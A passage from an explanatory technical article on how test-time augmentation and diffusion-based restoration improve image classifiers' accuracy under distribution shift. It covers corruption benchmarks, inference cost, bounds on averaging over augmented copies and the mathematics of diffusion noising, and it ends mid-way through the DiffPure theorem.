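# Test-time augmentation and diffusion-based input restoration under distribution shift: accuracy gains and inference cost

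## What the two methods do and the terms they rest on

Test-time augmentation and diffusion-based input restoration are two ways to raise a trained image classifier's accuracy on pictures that differ from its training data. Test-time augmentation runs the classifier on several altered copies of a picture and averages its predictions. Diffusion-based restoration uses a generative model to make the picture look more like the training data before the classifier runs. Both methods work at test time, when the model is in use and correct labels are not available, and neither changes the classifier's weights.

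The accuracy loss these methods address is large. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network long used as a standard test model, correctly classifies about 76% of ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 object classes and 1.2 million training images. In *Back to the Source*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured 18.7% for the same network on versions of those photographs heavily damaged by software that added noise, blur, bad weather or compression. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, give the drop as 76.1% to 18%. Newer architectures lose less accuracy, but ConvNeXt-B, the strongest of the five networks that Gao and colleagues tried, still fell from 83.9% to 45.6%.

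### How inputs change

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data, also called its source data, and the data it receives in use. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, a survey by Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023), lists such ordinary causes as lighting, new sensor hardware and the passage of time. Most work on the two methods concerns covariate shift, a narrower case in which the inputs change but the relation between an input and its correct label does not. Sreeram and colleagues give the example of wildfire haze that turns the light orange, so that familiar objects look different but keep the same labels.

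A corruption is damage to an image, such as noise, blur, fog or compression. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, describe corruptions as low-level distortions of colour, texture or geometry that leave the meaning of the picture intact. A change of style alters the image more. For example, an embroidered lighthouse has almost none of the surface texture of a photographed one, though people recognise it at once. In an attack, someone deliberately computes a small change to the image to make a given classifier fail.

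*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy over a set of corruptions, ideally weighted by how often each occurs in the world. It defines adversarial robustness as the classifier's accuracy under the worst change within a small size limit. A classifier can do well on average and still fail in the worst case, so high accuracy on foggy images is no evidence that it can withstand an attacker.

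### One foggy photograph, treated both ways

Suppose a classifier receives a photograph of a lighthouse in fog and wrongly labels it "cliff".

Test-time augmentation cuts five crops from the photograph (the centre and the four corners) and adds the mirror image of each. The classifier runs on all ten copies and produces a probability for every class each time. The method averages these probabilities across the copies and picks the class with the highest average. The classifier may label a crop full of rock "cliff", but the other nine copies can outweigh that error. Averaging does not remove the effect of the fog, which is in all ten copies. The method helps only to the extent that the error depends on how the picture is framed, so that predictions differ between copies.

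Restoration needs a second network, a diffusion model. To train one, engineers add random noise to clean photographs and teach the network to predict the noise, so that subtracting the prediction leaves a cleaner picture. They do this at every noise level, from faint grain to pure noise. After training, the network can start from pure noise and produce a plausible new photograph by removing a little noise at a time.

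Restoration starts partway through that process. A program adds a moderate amount of noise to the foggy lighthouse photograph, enough to hide some of the fog and some of the detail, and the diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps. Because the model was trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the detail it fills in is typical of them. With luck, the restored image shows the lighthouse without fog, and the unchanged classifier labels it correctly.

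Whether the restoration works depends largely on the noise level. Gao and colleagues point out that with too much noise, the diffusion model can no longer preserve the object's class, so the lighthouse might come back as some other tower. The fog remains if there is too little noise. Their method, diffusion-driven adaptation (DDA), has two safeguards. At every denoising step, it moves the picture slightly towards the coarse structure of the original photograph. At the end, it averages the classifier's probabilities for the original and restored pictures, in case the restoration did harm.

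Neither method was first developed to handle distribution shift. Averaging over ten crops goes back to Krizhevsky and colleagues, who used it in 2012 with the image classifier AlexNet to gain a little accuracy on ordinary test images. *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues, 2020) reports that they took five patches of 224 by 224 pixels and their horizontal reflections, then averaged the network's ten outputs. Later ImageNet papers added rescaled copies, mostly as a minor detail in work with a different main contribution. Shanmugam and colleagues treat 30 copies as the standard policy, made from five crops, each with and without mirroring, at three zoom levels.

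Restoration grew out of defences against adversarial images, which an attacker has altered. Gao and colleagues name DiffPure as the closest predecessor of their own method. DiffPure adds a fixed amount of noise to a suspect image and then removes it with a diffusion model, so papers often call the procedure purification. It is also called input adaptation. This suits attacks well because the attacker's change is small and precise, and a larger amount of random noise should overwhelm it. Heavy fog makes a large change across broad areas of the picture, so it was an open question how well the method would work there.

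### The test sets

Nearly all the accuracy figures for these methods come from a few public test sets, and what the scores mean depends on how those sets were built.

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The types are three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. They discourage training on these corruptions because the benchmark is meant to measure performance on corruptions that are new to the model.

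Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark's official score divides a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet. For a classifier $f$ and a corruption type $c$, with $E_{s,c}$ the error rate at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{AlexNet}}$$

The mean over all 15 types, written as a percentage, is the mean corruption error (mCE). AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scores 76.7, so it makes roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet. This figure is unrelated to its 76% accuracy on clean photographs. It scores 66 on fog and 89 on frosted-glass blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a version that subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing. On that measure, the progress from AlexNet to ResNet was negligible, because corruption raised the newer networks'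 error rates by about as much as it raised AlexNet's, even though they made fewer errors on both clean and corrupted images.

Many papers report plain accuracy instead of the mCE, either at severity 5 alone or averaged over all five severities. ResNet-50's error rate differs by more than 20 percentage points between these two conventions, so ImageNet-C figures are comparable only if they use the same one.

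A method can also suit one benchmark's corruptions without having trained on them. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to detect this. They generated 30 new corruption types, kept the ten least similar to ImageNet-C's in a trained network's feature space, and set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 makes about as many errors on the new set as on the old. They then retested several training recipes that had done well on ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian, which adds square patches of noise to training images, cut the error by almost nine points on ImageNet-C but by only about one on ImageNet-C-bar. Restoration should be tested the same way, since three of ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types are noise and diffusion models are trained to remove noise.

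The usual test set for changes of style is ImageNet-R, introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020). It contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos and origami. Annotators for the original ImageNet were told to collect only photographs, so classifiers trained on it learn from few such images.

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs, also from 200 classes, that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, chose because ResNet-50 gets them wrong. They ran two versions of the network on ten crops of every candidate and threw out any image that either version classified correctly on even one crop. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 passed this filter, and the final selection kept 80. People classify about 90% of the set correctly. Averaging can recover little for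 a ResNet-50 like those used in the selection, because it gets all ten standard crops wrong. ImageNet-A is also difficult for restoration, because the photographs have no noise or blur to remove.

CIFAR-10-C applies the 15 corruption types of ImageNet-C to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes. Experiments on it take little compute, which makes it attractive for testing slow methods. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), for example, uses it at severity 5.

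The table gives the error rates of ordinary classifiers on each set, with no defence of any kind.

| Test set | Classifier | Error | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation photographs | ResNet-50 | 23.9% | Hendrycks and Dietterich |
| ImageNet-C, average over severities | ResNet-50 | 58.1% | Mintun and colleagues |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | ResNet-50 | 81.3% | Gao and colleagues |
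| ImageNet-C-bar, average over severities | ResNet-50 | 57.7% | Mintun and colleagues |
| ImageNet-R | ResNet-50 | 63.9% (7.9% on ordinary images of the same classes) | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| ImageNet-A | DenseNet-121 | about 98% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10-C, average over severities | WideResNet-40-2 | 27.0% | Mintun and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 | 26-layer ResNet | 40.8% | Wang and colleagues |

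### Counting the cost

Inference cost is the computation needed to run a trained model. Its basic unit is the forward pass, which is one run of a network on one input. A plain classifier needs one pass per image, and averaging its predictions over K augmented copies of the image needs K passes. Restoration needs a pass of the diffusion network for every denoising step, and that network is usually much larger than the classifier.

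How long a user waits depends on both the number of passes and whether they can run in parallel. Latency is the time until one prediction is ready, and throughput is the number of predictions completed per second. The two measures differ because graphics chips process images in batches. A chip that takes 100 milliseconds to process a batch of 64 images has a latency of 100 milliseconds and a throughput of 640 images per second. The ten copies of the lighthouse can be processed as one batch, so on a chip with spare capacity the latency may hardly rise, though a busy server would handle only about a tenth as many photographs. Denoising steps must run in sequence because each one starts from the output of the previous step. Every step therefore adds to the latency, and the total can be hundreds of times that of the plain classifier.

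How much a delay matters depends on the use. Sreeram and colleagues observe that a correct prediction is useless if it arrives after a robot has committed to an action, while a brief delay matters little in an app that tags photographs during a bulk upload.

### Rival methods and the abbreviation "TTA"

Experiments on the two methods often compare them with methods that change the classifier instead of the input. The common ones modify batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature using a mean and variance ordinarily computed from the training data. AdaBN, from *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* (2016), recomputes these statistics on the new data and changes nothing else. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) states the assumption behind AdaBN, which is that the network's weights encode the task and the statistics encode the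 kind of data. Tent also recomputes the statistics, then adjusts each layer's scale and offset to make the predictions on each batch more confident by lowering their entropy.

Wang and colleagues measured an average error on ImageNet-C of 49.9% with recomputed statistics alone and 44.0% with Tent. Those are strong results for little computation, but they depend on having many similar images. Gao and colleagues found that Tent does worse on small batches, on images in a non-random order and on mixtures of several corruptions. Restoration treats each image separately, so these conditions don't affect it.

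"TTA" has two meanings in this literature. Shanmugam and colleagues use it for test-time augmentation, while Sreeram and colleagues use it for test-time adaptation, the wider family of methods that change the model or the input during use with only unlabelled inputs. This family includes Tent and diffusion restoration. MEMO fits both meanings because, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), it averages the predictions over augmented copies and then adapts the model by minimising the entropy of that average. "Corruption" also has two meanings. Shanmugam and colleagues use it for a correct prediction that averaging turns wrong, whereas in the work on ImageNet-C it always means a damaged image.

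## The mathematics of averaging over augmented copies

To write test-time augmentation as a formula, let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a classifier gives to class $y$ for image $x$, and let $a_1, \dots, a_K$ be K alterations, such as crops and mirror images. The averaged prediction is

$$\bar{p}_K(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y \mid a_k(x))$$

The alterations can be a fixed list, such as the ten standard crops, or random draws. For random draws, *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) treats the sum as an estimate of the mean over all possible alterations. If the alteration is random noise, the average can support mathematical guarantees against an attacker.

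Some programs average the classifier's raw class scores, called logits, before converting them to probabilities, as Shanmugam and colleagues do in their plain-average baseline. This is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling to sum to one, so a near-zero probability from one copy counts more heavily against a class than it would if the probabilities were averaged directly.

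### The convexity bound

Log loss is a standard measure of how bad a prediction is. It equals $-\log p(y \mid x)$ for the correct class $y$, so it is zero for a prediction that is certain and right, and it grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero. The function $-\log$ is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards. By Jensen's inequality, the value of a convex function at an average is never above the average of its values:

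$$-\log \bar{p}_K(y \mid x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} -\log p(y \mid a_k(x))$$

The two sides of the bound are equal only if every copy gives the correct class the same probability. Log loss is also a convex function of the logits, so the same bound holds when a program averages logits instead.

Suppose a model assigns the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.1 on another. The log losses are 0.11 and 2.30, with a mean of 1.20. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.5, which has a log loss of 0.69, lower than the mean loss of the two copies. But if the first copy is the original photograph, averaging raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.69 compared with using that photograph alone.

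The bound compares the loss of the averaged prediction with the mean loss over the augmented copies, not with the loss on the original image. If augmentation makes an image harder to classify, that mean rises, and the averaged prediction can have a loss below the mean but still above the loss on the original image.

### One prediction rescued and one broken

The bound also does not extend to accuracy, because classification error is not a convex function of the predicted probabilities. The table gives made-up predictions for two photographs of lighthouses, with three possible classes. The first copy of each is the unaltered photograph.

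| Photograph | Copy | Lighthouse | Cliff | Water tower | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Untouched | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | Cliff |
| A | Left crop | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | Lighthouse |
| A | Right crop | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Lighthouse |
| A | **Average** | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Lighthouse |
| B | Untouched | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Lighthouse |
| B | Left crop | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | Lighthouse |
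| B | Right crop | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | Cliff |
| B | **Average** | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.10 | Cliff |

Averaging corrects the prediction for photograph A but makes the prediction for photograph B wrong. The model classifies two of B's three copies correctly, but it favours the lighthouse only narrowly on those two and assigns a very high probability to a wrong label on the crop full of rock. A majority vote would have kept the correct label. The convexity bound still holds for B, because the log loss of the averaged prediction (1.10) is below the mean loss over the copies (1.50). It is nevertheless higher than the loss on the untouched photograph alone (0.69).

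Shanmugam and colleagues found that the errors introduced by averaging follow a pattern. Crops favour small or off-centre objects, so averaging changed the prediction for one image from the correct label, "palace", to "dome". Zooming in makes a leatherback turtle easier to confuse with a terrapin, because the two differ partly in size. A crop of a rose keeps the petal texture that identifies it, but a crop of a bougainvillea can lose the white stamen. Plain averaging gives every augmentation the same weight for every class, so it cannot account for these differences.

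A comparison with the untouched image needs more information than the convexity bound uses. Bai, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?*, derived one for two classes and a single extra copy. Let $e$ be the error rate on untouched images, $e_A$ the error rate on the copies, and $d$ the share of images on which the two answers differ. Rewritten in these terms, their result is

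$$\text{change in risk from averaging} = \frac{e_A - e}{2} - \frac{d}{4}$$

Averaging therefore helps if the answers differ on more than $2(e_A - e)$ of the images. With error rates of 20% on the originals and 26% on the copies, they would have to differ on more than 12%.

This benefit from disagreement depends on how the formula scores a tie. Each answer is +1 or −1, so two different answers average to zero, which the squared-error risk counts as a quarter of a mistake. If a coin toss settled every tie, the expected error rate would be exactly $(e + e_A)/2$, and disagreement would bring no benefit. A real classifier outputs probabilities, so when two copies disagree, their average favors the more confident answer. Averaging then helps to the extent that the classifier is more confident when it is right, which was not the case for photograph B.

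### Variance and the number of copies

How many copies are worth running depends on how similar their errors are. Suppose that, across the test images, the error in each copy's score for the correct class has variance $s^2$, and that the errors of any two copies have correlation $r$. The variance of the mean of K such errors contains K variances and $K(K-1)$ covariances:

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\left[K s^2 + K(K-1)\, r s^2\right] = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{K}\right)$$

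As K grows, the variance of the average falls from $s^2$ towards $r s^2$. K copies reduce it by $s^2(1-r)(1-1/K)$, which is a fraction $1 - 1/K$ of the reduction from infinitely many copies, $s^2(1-r)$, whatever $r$ is. Two copies therefore give half of the possible reduction, ten give 90%, and the standard 30 give about 97%. The number of forward passes grows in proportion to K.

The correlation limits how much averaging can reduce the variance. The next table uses $r = 0.8$, so even infinitely many copies would remove only a fifth of the variance.

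| Copies (forward passes) | Remaining variance | Remaining standard deviation | Share of possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 $s^2$ | 1.000 $s$ | 0% |
| 4 | 0.850 $s^2$ | 0.922 $s$ | 75% |
| 16 | 0.813 $s^2$ | 0.901 $s$ | 93.8% |
| 64 | 0.803 $s^2$ | 0.896 $s$ | 98.4% |

Going from 16 copies to 64 costs 48 more forward passes per image and removes less than 1% of the original variance.

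To see why a shared error survives, split the error of copy $k$ on image $x$ into three parts:

$$\text{error}_k(x) = b + u(x) + v_k(x)$$

Here $b$ is the mean error over all images and copies, $u(x)$ is the further error shared by all copies of image $x$, and $v_k(x)$ is the remaining error specific to copy $k$. Averaging reduces only $v_k(x)$. Fog affects every copy, so the error it causes is mostly in $b$ and $u(x)$ and remains after averaging. For independent random copies, $r$ is the variance of $u$ divided by $s^2$. The constant $b$ does not affect the variance, but it adds $b^2$ to the mean squared error, which is $b^2 + s^2(r + (1-r)/K)$.

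Some papers give a more favourable rule. *RiSE* (2026), a paper on finding forged regions in images, derives a variance that falls in proportion to 1/K, as if $r$ were zero. The two results are consistent because *RiSE* considers random copies of a single image, so $u(x)$ is constant and only the variation between copies remains. As $K$ grows, the average converges to the mean prediction for that image's copies, which may be wrong.

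For example, suppose that over random copies of one image, the probability of the correct class exceeds that of its only serious rival by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the average gap is roughly normally distributed, the chance of a wrong label is 37% with one copy, 25% with four, 9% with 16 and 0.4% with 64. If the mean gap is −0.1 instead, these are the chances of a correct label, so extra copies make the mistake almost certain. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, saw signs of such an error shared across copies of small medical images, where accuracy usually fell sharply with one altered copy and did not fully recover with 100.

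### Kimura's analysis of squared error

*Understanding Test-Time Augmentation* (Kimura, 2024) analyzes squared error for numerical outputs. Its first theorem, the counterpart of the log-loss bound, shows that the expected squared error of the averaged prediction is at most the mean expected squared error of the predictions on the individual copies. The proof uses the model's errors on the altered copies, although the introduction describes the comparison as one with the average error of "an original model".

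For squared error, the size of the gain is known exactly. It equals what Kimura calls the ambiguity, which is the mean squared distance between the copies' outputs and their average:

$$\text{error of the average} = \text{mean error of the copies} - \text{ambiguity}$$

(His closing proposition has a plus sign here, but his derivation gives a minus.) For the two copies that scored 0.9 and 0.1, with a target of 1, the mean squared error is 0.41 and the ambiguity is 0.16, so the average has an error of 0.41 − 0.16 = 0.25. Averaging works best when the copies are accurate but disagree with each other.

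A second theorem gives a much larger reduction in error. If the errors have a mean of zero and are uncorrelated, averaging m copies divides the squared error by m, which is the special case $b = 0$ and $r = 0$ of the formula above. But when discussing weights, Kimura notes that the correlations between copies will be very high because they all pass through the same network. The theorem is therefore best read as an ideal limit.

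He also derives the best weights for copies of unequal quality. Let $\Gamma_{ij}$ be the mean product of the errors of copies $i$ and $j$. A weighted average has error $\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j \Gamma_{ij}$, and the weights that minimise it, subject to summing to one, are

$$w_i = \frac{\sum_j (\Gamma^{-1})_{ij}}{\sum_k \sum_j (\Gamma^{-1})_{kj}}$$

Suppose an untouched image has a squared error of 1 and an altered copy has a squared error of 2. If the mean product of their errors is 0.2, the plain average has a squared error of (1 + 2 + 0.4)/4 = 0.85, so adding the worse copy helps. If the mean product is 1.2, the plain average has a squared error of 1.35, and the untouched image alone is better. The formula then gives the altered copy a weight of −1/3. Kimura defines weights as zero or more, so the best allowed choice is to ignore the copy.

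These weights are hard to use in practice. Very similar copies make the matrix $\Gamma$ nearly singular, so small errors in estimating it can change the weights a lot. Estimating $\Gamma$ also requires correct labels, which are not available at test time. A matrix estimated on source data may not suit shifted images.

With equal weights, dropping a copy can lower the error. Kimura simulated this with 100 random error matrices and found that removing a copy did not raise the error in about 38% of trials at a correlation of 0.33, and in about 49% at 0.99. The simulation used no real network, so these percentages are weak evidence about any particular set of crops.

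### Averaging over exact symmetries

A guarantee relative to the untouched image is possible if the alterations leave the distribution of images unchanged. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) develops this case for alterations that form a group. A group is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, a way to undo each member, and the result of applying any two members in turn. Doing nothing and mirroring form a group of two, and rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group of four. An image's orbit is the set of versions that the group can produce from it, and averaging over the whole orbit gives the same result whichever version you start from.

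The key assumption is exact invariance. For a random image $X$ with label $Y$ and any transformation $g$ in the group, the pair $(gX, Y)$ must have the same distribution as $(X, Y)$. For mirroring, this means that a mirrored lighthouse is still a lighthouse and that each photograph is as likely to occur as its mirror image. Write $\ell$ for log loss or any other convex loss, and $\bar{p}$ for the average over the orbit. Then

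$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\bar{p}(X), Y) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_g\,\mathbb{E}\,\ell(p(gX), Y) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\,\ell(p(X), Y)$$

The inequality is the convexity bound. The equality holds because, under exact invariance, augmented images have the same expected loss as the originals. Averaging therefore cannot raise the expected loss, although it can raise the loss on individual images.

Chen and colleagues wrote mainly about augmenting training data, but their central lemma covers any function with finite variance, including a trained classifier with fixed weights. The lemma also splits the variance of a prediction into the variance of its orbit average and the mean variance within an orbit. These correspond to $r s^2$ and $(1-r)s^2$ above, and averaging over the orbit removes the second. In a simulation, they estimated a 100-dimensional mean vector that stays the same when its entries are reversed.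 Averaging each noisy observation with its own reversal halved the squared error, as the formula predicts for K = 2 and $r = 0$.

The variance result also holds for K chosen transformations instead of the whole group. The reduction then equals the average variance among the K predictions, so Chen and colleagues advise choosing transformations whose predictions vary a lot. They also show that most of the lemma holds without a group, but only if the altered images have the same distribution as the originals. Crops do not form a group, because the discarded pixels cannot be restored, and they meet the distribution condition only roughly, because they enlarge objects and cut off their edges.

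Some groups are far too large to average over completely. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Test-Time Symmetrization*, give the example of a graph with 20 nodes, which has about $2 \times 10^{18}$ equivalent numberings, and study language models whose answers change with the numbering. They prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, K random members of a group $G$ approximate the full average with a relative error of at most

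$$\frac{8}{3}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|G|/\delta)}{K}}$$

where the error is relative to how much the model's output varies over the orbit. For the 20-node graph, a relative error of one half with 99% certainty takes about 1,300 numberings. That is a high number because one random set has to work for every possible model at once. For a single model fixed in advance, four random numberings achieve the same relative error in the root-mean-square sense. The full average itself can still be wrong, since averaging makes the answer independent of the numbering but not necessarily correct.

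If the invariance is only approximate, averaging introduces a bias. Chen and colleagues measure the departure from invariance with the Wasserstein distance $W$, which is the least average distance by which probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Here it compares the outputs on altered and unaltered inputs. Averaging reduces the mean squared error by the variance within orbits, give or take at most

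$$\Delta = W\,(W + 2B + 4M)$$

where $B$ is the size of the original bias and $M$ is the largest possible length of the output vector. For class probabilities, $M$ can be 1. Even with no bias and a small $W$ of 0.05, $\Delta$ is about 0.20, so the predictions for a typical image would need a total variance above 0.20 before the formula guaranteed an improvement. Averaging may still help below that level, but without a guarantee.

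### Which assumptions fail under distribution shift

The convexity bound makes no assumption about the data, so it holds under any shift. Exact invariance can also hold under shift, because it is an assumption about the test images, not the training data. If each foggy photograph is as likely to occur as its mirror image, averaging the classifier's predictions over the two cannot raise the expected log loss, however inaccurate the classifier is in fog. The assumption fails for mirroring if the shift affects the left and right sides of the image differently, as when dirt covers the left side of a fixed camera's lens. Crops, zooms and colour changes do not satisfy the assumption exactly even on source data.

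Distribution shift most clearly violates Kimura's assumption of zero-mean errors. Fog, blur and noise tend to lower the score of the correct class in every copy, so $b$ is no longer zero. The assumption of uncorrelated errors is unrealistic even without a shift, and damage that affects every copy gives the errors another common cause.

Based on his last result, he recommends training with the same alterations used at test time. This lowers the mean loss of the copies on source data, which is the right-hand side of the convexity bound. It also teaches the model to give the same answer for every copy, which leaves less variance for averaging to remove. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model may stop giving consistent answers when the data shift. Averaging then has more variance to remove, but the error that all copies share may also have grown, and none of these results determines which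 effect is larger.

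## The mathematics of restoring an input with a diffusion model

Restoration tries to remove a corruption such as fog from an image, whereas averaging over copies of the image cannot remove an error that the corruption causes in all of them. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) gave the basic formulas for noising and denoising, and DiffPure uses a continuous-time version of them.

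### Adding noise

Let $x_0$ be an image, written as a list of colour values between −1 and 1. Noising takes up to $T$ steps. Step $t$ shrinks the values slightly and adds Gaussian noise with a small variance $\beta_t$, which the designer fixes in advance. A program can jump straight to the result of the first $t$ steps:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad a_t = (1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2)\cdots(1-\beta_t)$$

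Here $\epsilon$ is a list of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, one for each colour value. Multiplying the image by $\sqrt{a_t}$ multiplies its variance by $a_t$, so $a_t$ is the share of the image's variance that is left, and $1-a_t$ is the variance of the noise. (It has nothing to do with the alterations $a_k$ in the formulas for averaging.)

Ho and colleagues set $T$ to 1,000 and increase $\beta_t$ linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. On that schedule, $a_t$ is about 0.90 after 100 steps, 0.79 after 150, 0.50 after 260 and 0.10 after 475. After all 1,000 steps it is about 0.00004, and the image is practically pure noise.

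### Training and the denoising step

The diffusion network, written $\epsilon_\theta$ with $\theta$ for its weights, takes a noised image and the step number $t$ and predicts the noise in the image. For each training example, a program picks a source photograph, a random step and fresh noise, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon,\; t\big)\big\|^2$$

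The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over photographs, steps and noise. The double bars denote the length of a vector, so the loss is the sum of the squared errors over all colour values. The model can be trained on photographs without labels.

One denoising step turns $x_t$ into the slightly cleaner $x_{t-1}$:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}} + \sigma_t z$$

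The numerator subtracts a small fraction, $b_t = \beta_t/\sqrt{1-a_t}$, of the predicted noise, and the division undoes the shrinking. The last term adds a little new noise, where $z$ is another list of standard normal numbers and $\sigma_t$ sets their size. A common choice is $\sigma_t^2 = \beta_t$. The final step leaves this term out. The new noise makes two runs on the same input give slightly different images.

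The training loss suits image generation better than restoration. In theory, the loss should give extra weight to steps with very little noise, but Ho and colleagues dropped that weighting so that training focused more on the harder steps with heavy noise, and the generated images improved. Restoration mostly uses the steps with little noise. On ImageNet, DiffPure uses only the first 150 of 1,000 steps, which make up 15% of the training examples if every step is sampled equally often.

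### The restoration procedure

For a damaged image $x'$, basic restoration has four steps:

1. Choose a noise level, which is a step number $t^*$ between 0 and $T$.
2. Draw random noise and compute the noised image $x'_{t^*}$ with the closed formula.
3. Apply the denoising step for $t = t^*$, then $t^*-1$, and so on down to 1.
4. Run the unchanged classifier on the result.

DiffPure follows exactly this procedure, and DDA also uses the input image to guide the third step. With $t^* = 0$, the classifier receives the damaged image unchanged. Setting $t^* = T$ destroys almost all of the input, so the diffusion model produces a random, unrelated photograph.

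### How noise hides the damage

If we add noise to a clean image $x$ and its damaged version $x'$ until a share $a$ of their variance is left, each noised image follows a Gaussian distribution. The means are $\sqrt{a}\,x$ and $\sqrt{a}\,x'$, and both distributions have variance $1-a$ in every colour value.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, taken over samples from the first, and it is zero only if the distributions are identical. For two Gaussians with equal variances, it is the squared distance between the means divided by twice the variance:

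$$D_{KL} = \frac{a\,\|x-x'\|^2}{2(1-a)}$$

Suppose that the distance $\|x-x'\|$ is 10. The divergence is then

- $0.9 \times 100 / 0.2 = 450$ for $a = 0.9$,
- $0.5 \times 100 / 1 = 50$ for $a = 0.5$,
- $0.1 \times 100 / 1.8 \approx 5.6$ for $a = 0.1$.

A distance of 10 is small for an image. A 256 by 256 pixel image has 196,608 colour values, so a change of this size spread evenly across them alters each by about 0.023, or three of the 255 brightness levels.

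Even at a divergence of 5.6, someone who had both originals and saw one noised image could tell which original it came from about 95% of the time. Restoration can work with much less noise than this because the diffusion model has learned what source images look like, so it assigns a higher probability to the clean original than to the damaged one.

An ideal diffusion model makes this precise. It returns an image with a probability that depends on two factors: how common such images are in the source data, and how well the image fits the noised input. Let $P(x)$ be the probability density of $x$ among source images. If the input was the damaged image, the second factor favours $x'$ over $x$, and the average logarithm of its advantage is exactly the KL divergence. So, on average, the clean image is the more probable result if

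$$\log\frac{P(x)}{P(x')} \;>\; \frac{a\,\|x-x'\|^2}{2(1-a)}$$

The left side measures how much more plausible the clean image is than the damaged one, and adding noise does not change it. The right side falls towards zero as the noise increases. Damage that makes an image very implausible, such as grain on every pixel, therefore takes little noise to remove. This comparison covers only two possible results, whereas the model can produce any image, but it shows that the noise must be strong enough to bring the right side below the left.

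### The same noise hides the class

The KL formula depends only on the distance between two images, so it applies equally to images of different classes. Suppose a small change to the top of the tower turns a lighthouse into a water tower. Both images are plausible photographs, so the left side of the inequality is close to zero. The model must then rely on the noised input to determine which image to return, but the noise also erases the information that distinguishes them.

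The table compares this change of class with faint grain and with fog. The distances are made up, and the step counts use the schedule of Ho and colleagues.

| Share of variance left, $a$ | Noising steps | KL for faint grain (distance 10) | KL for lighthouse to water tower (distance 40) | KL for fog (distance 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 100 | 450 | 7,200 | 45,000 |
| 0.5 | about 260 | 50 | 800 | 5,000 |
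| 0.1 | about 475 | 5.6 | 89 | 556 |

In every row, the divergence for the change of class is 16 times that for the grain, and the divergence for the fog is about six times that for the change of class. More noise shrinks all three by the same factor, so the fog is easier to detect than the change of class at every noise level. The model can still turn a foggy image into a clear one, but only if it assigns foggy images a much lower probability than clear ones.

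At a divergence of 89, an ideal model would almost never confuse those two particular images. The total chance of confusion is higher, because there are many plausible water towers and their probabilities add up. A real diffusion network also makes its own errors.

### What the DiffPure theorem proves

The KL formula covers a single pair of images. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, the paper that introduced DiffPure, proved a result for whole distributions. Let $P_t$ be the distribution of clean images after noising for a time $t$, and let $Q_t$ be the same for perturbed images. Then

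$$\frac{d}{dt}D_{KL}(P_t\,\|\,Q_t) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta(t)\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla\log P_t(x) - \nabla\log Q_t(x)\big\|^2 \;\le\; 0$$

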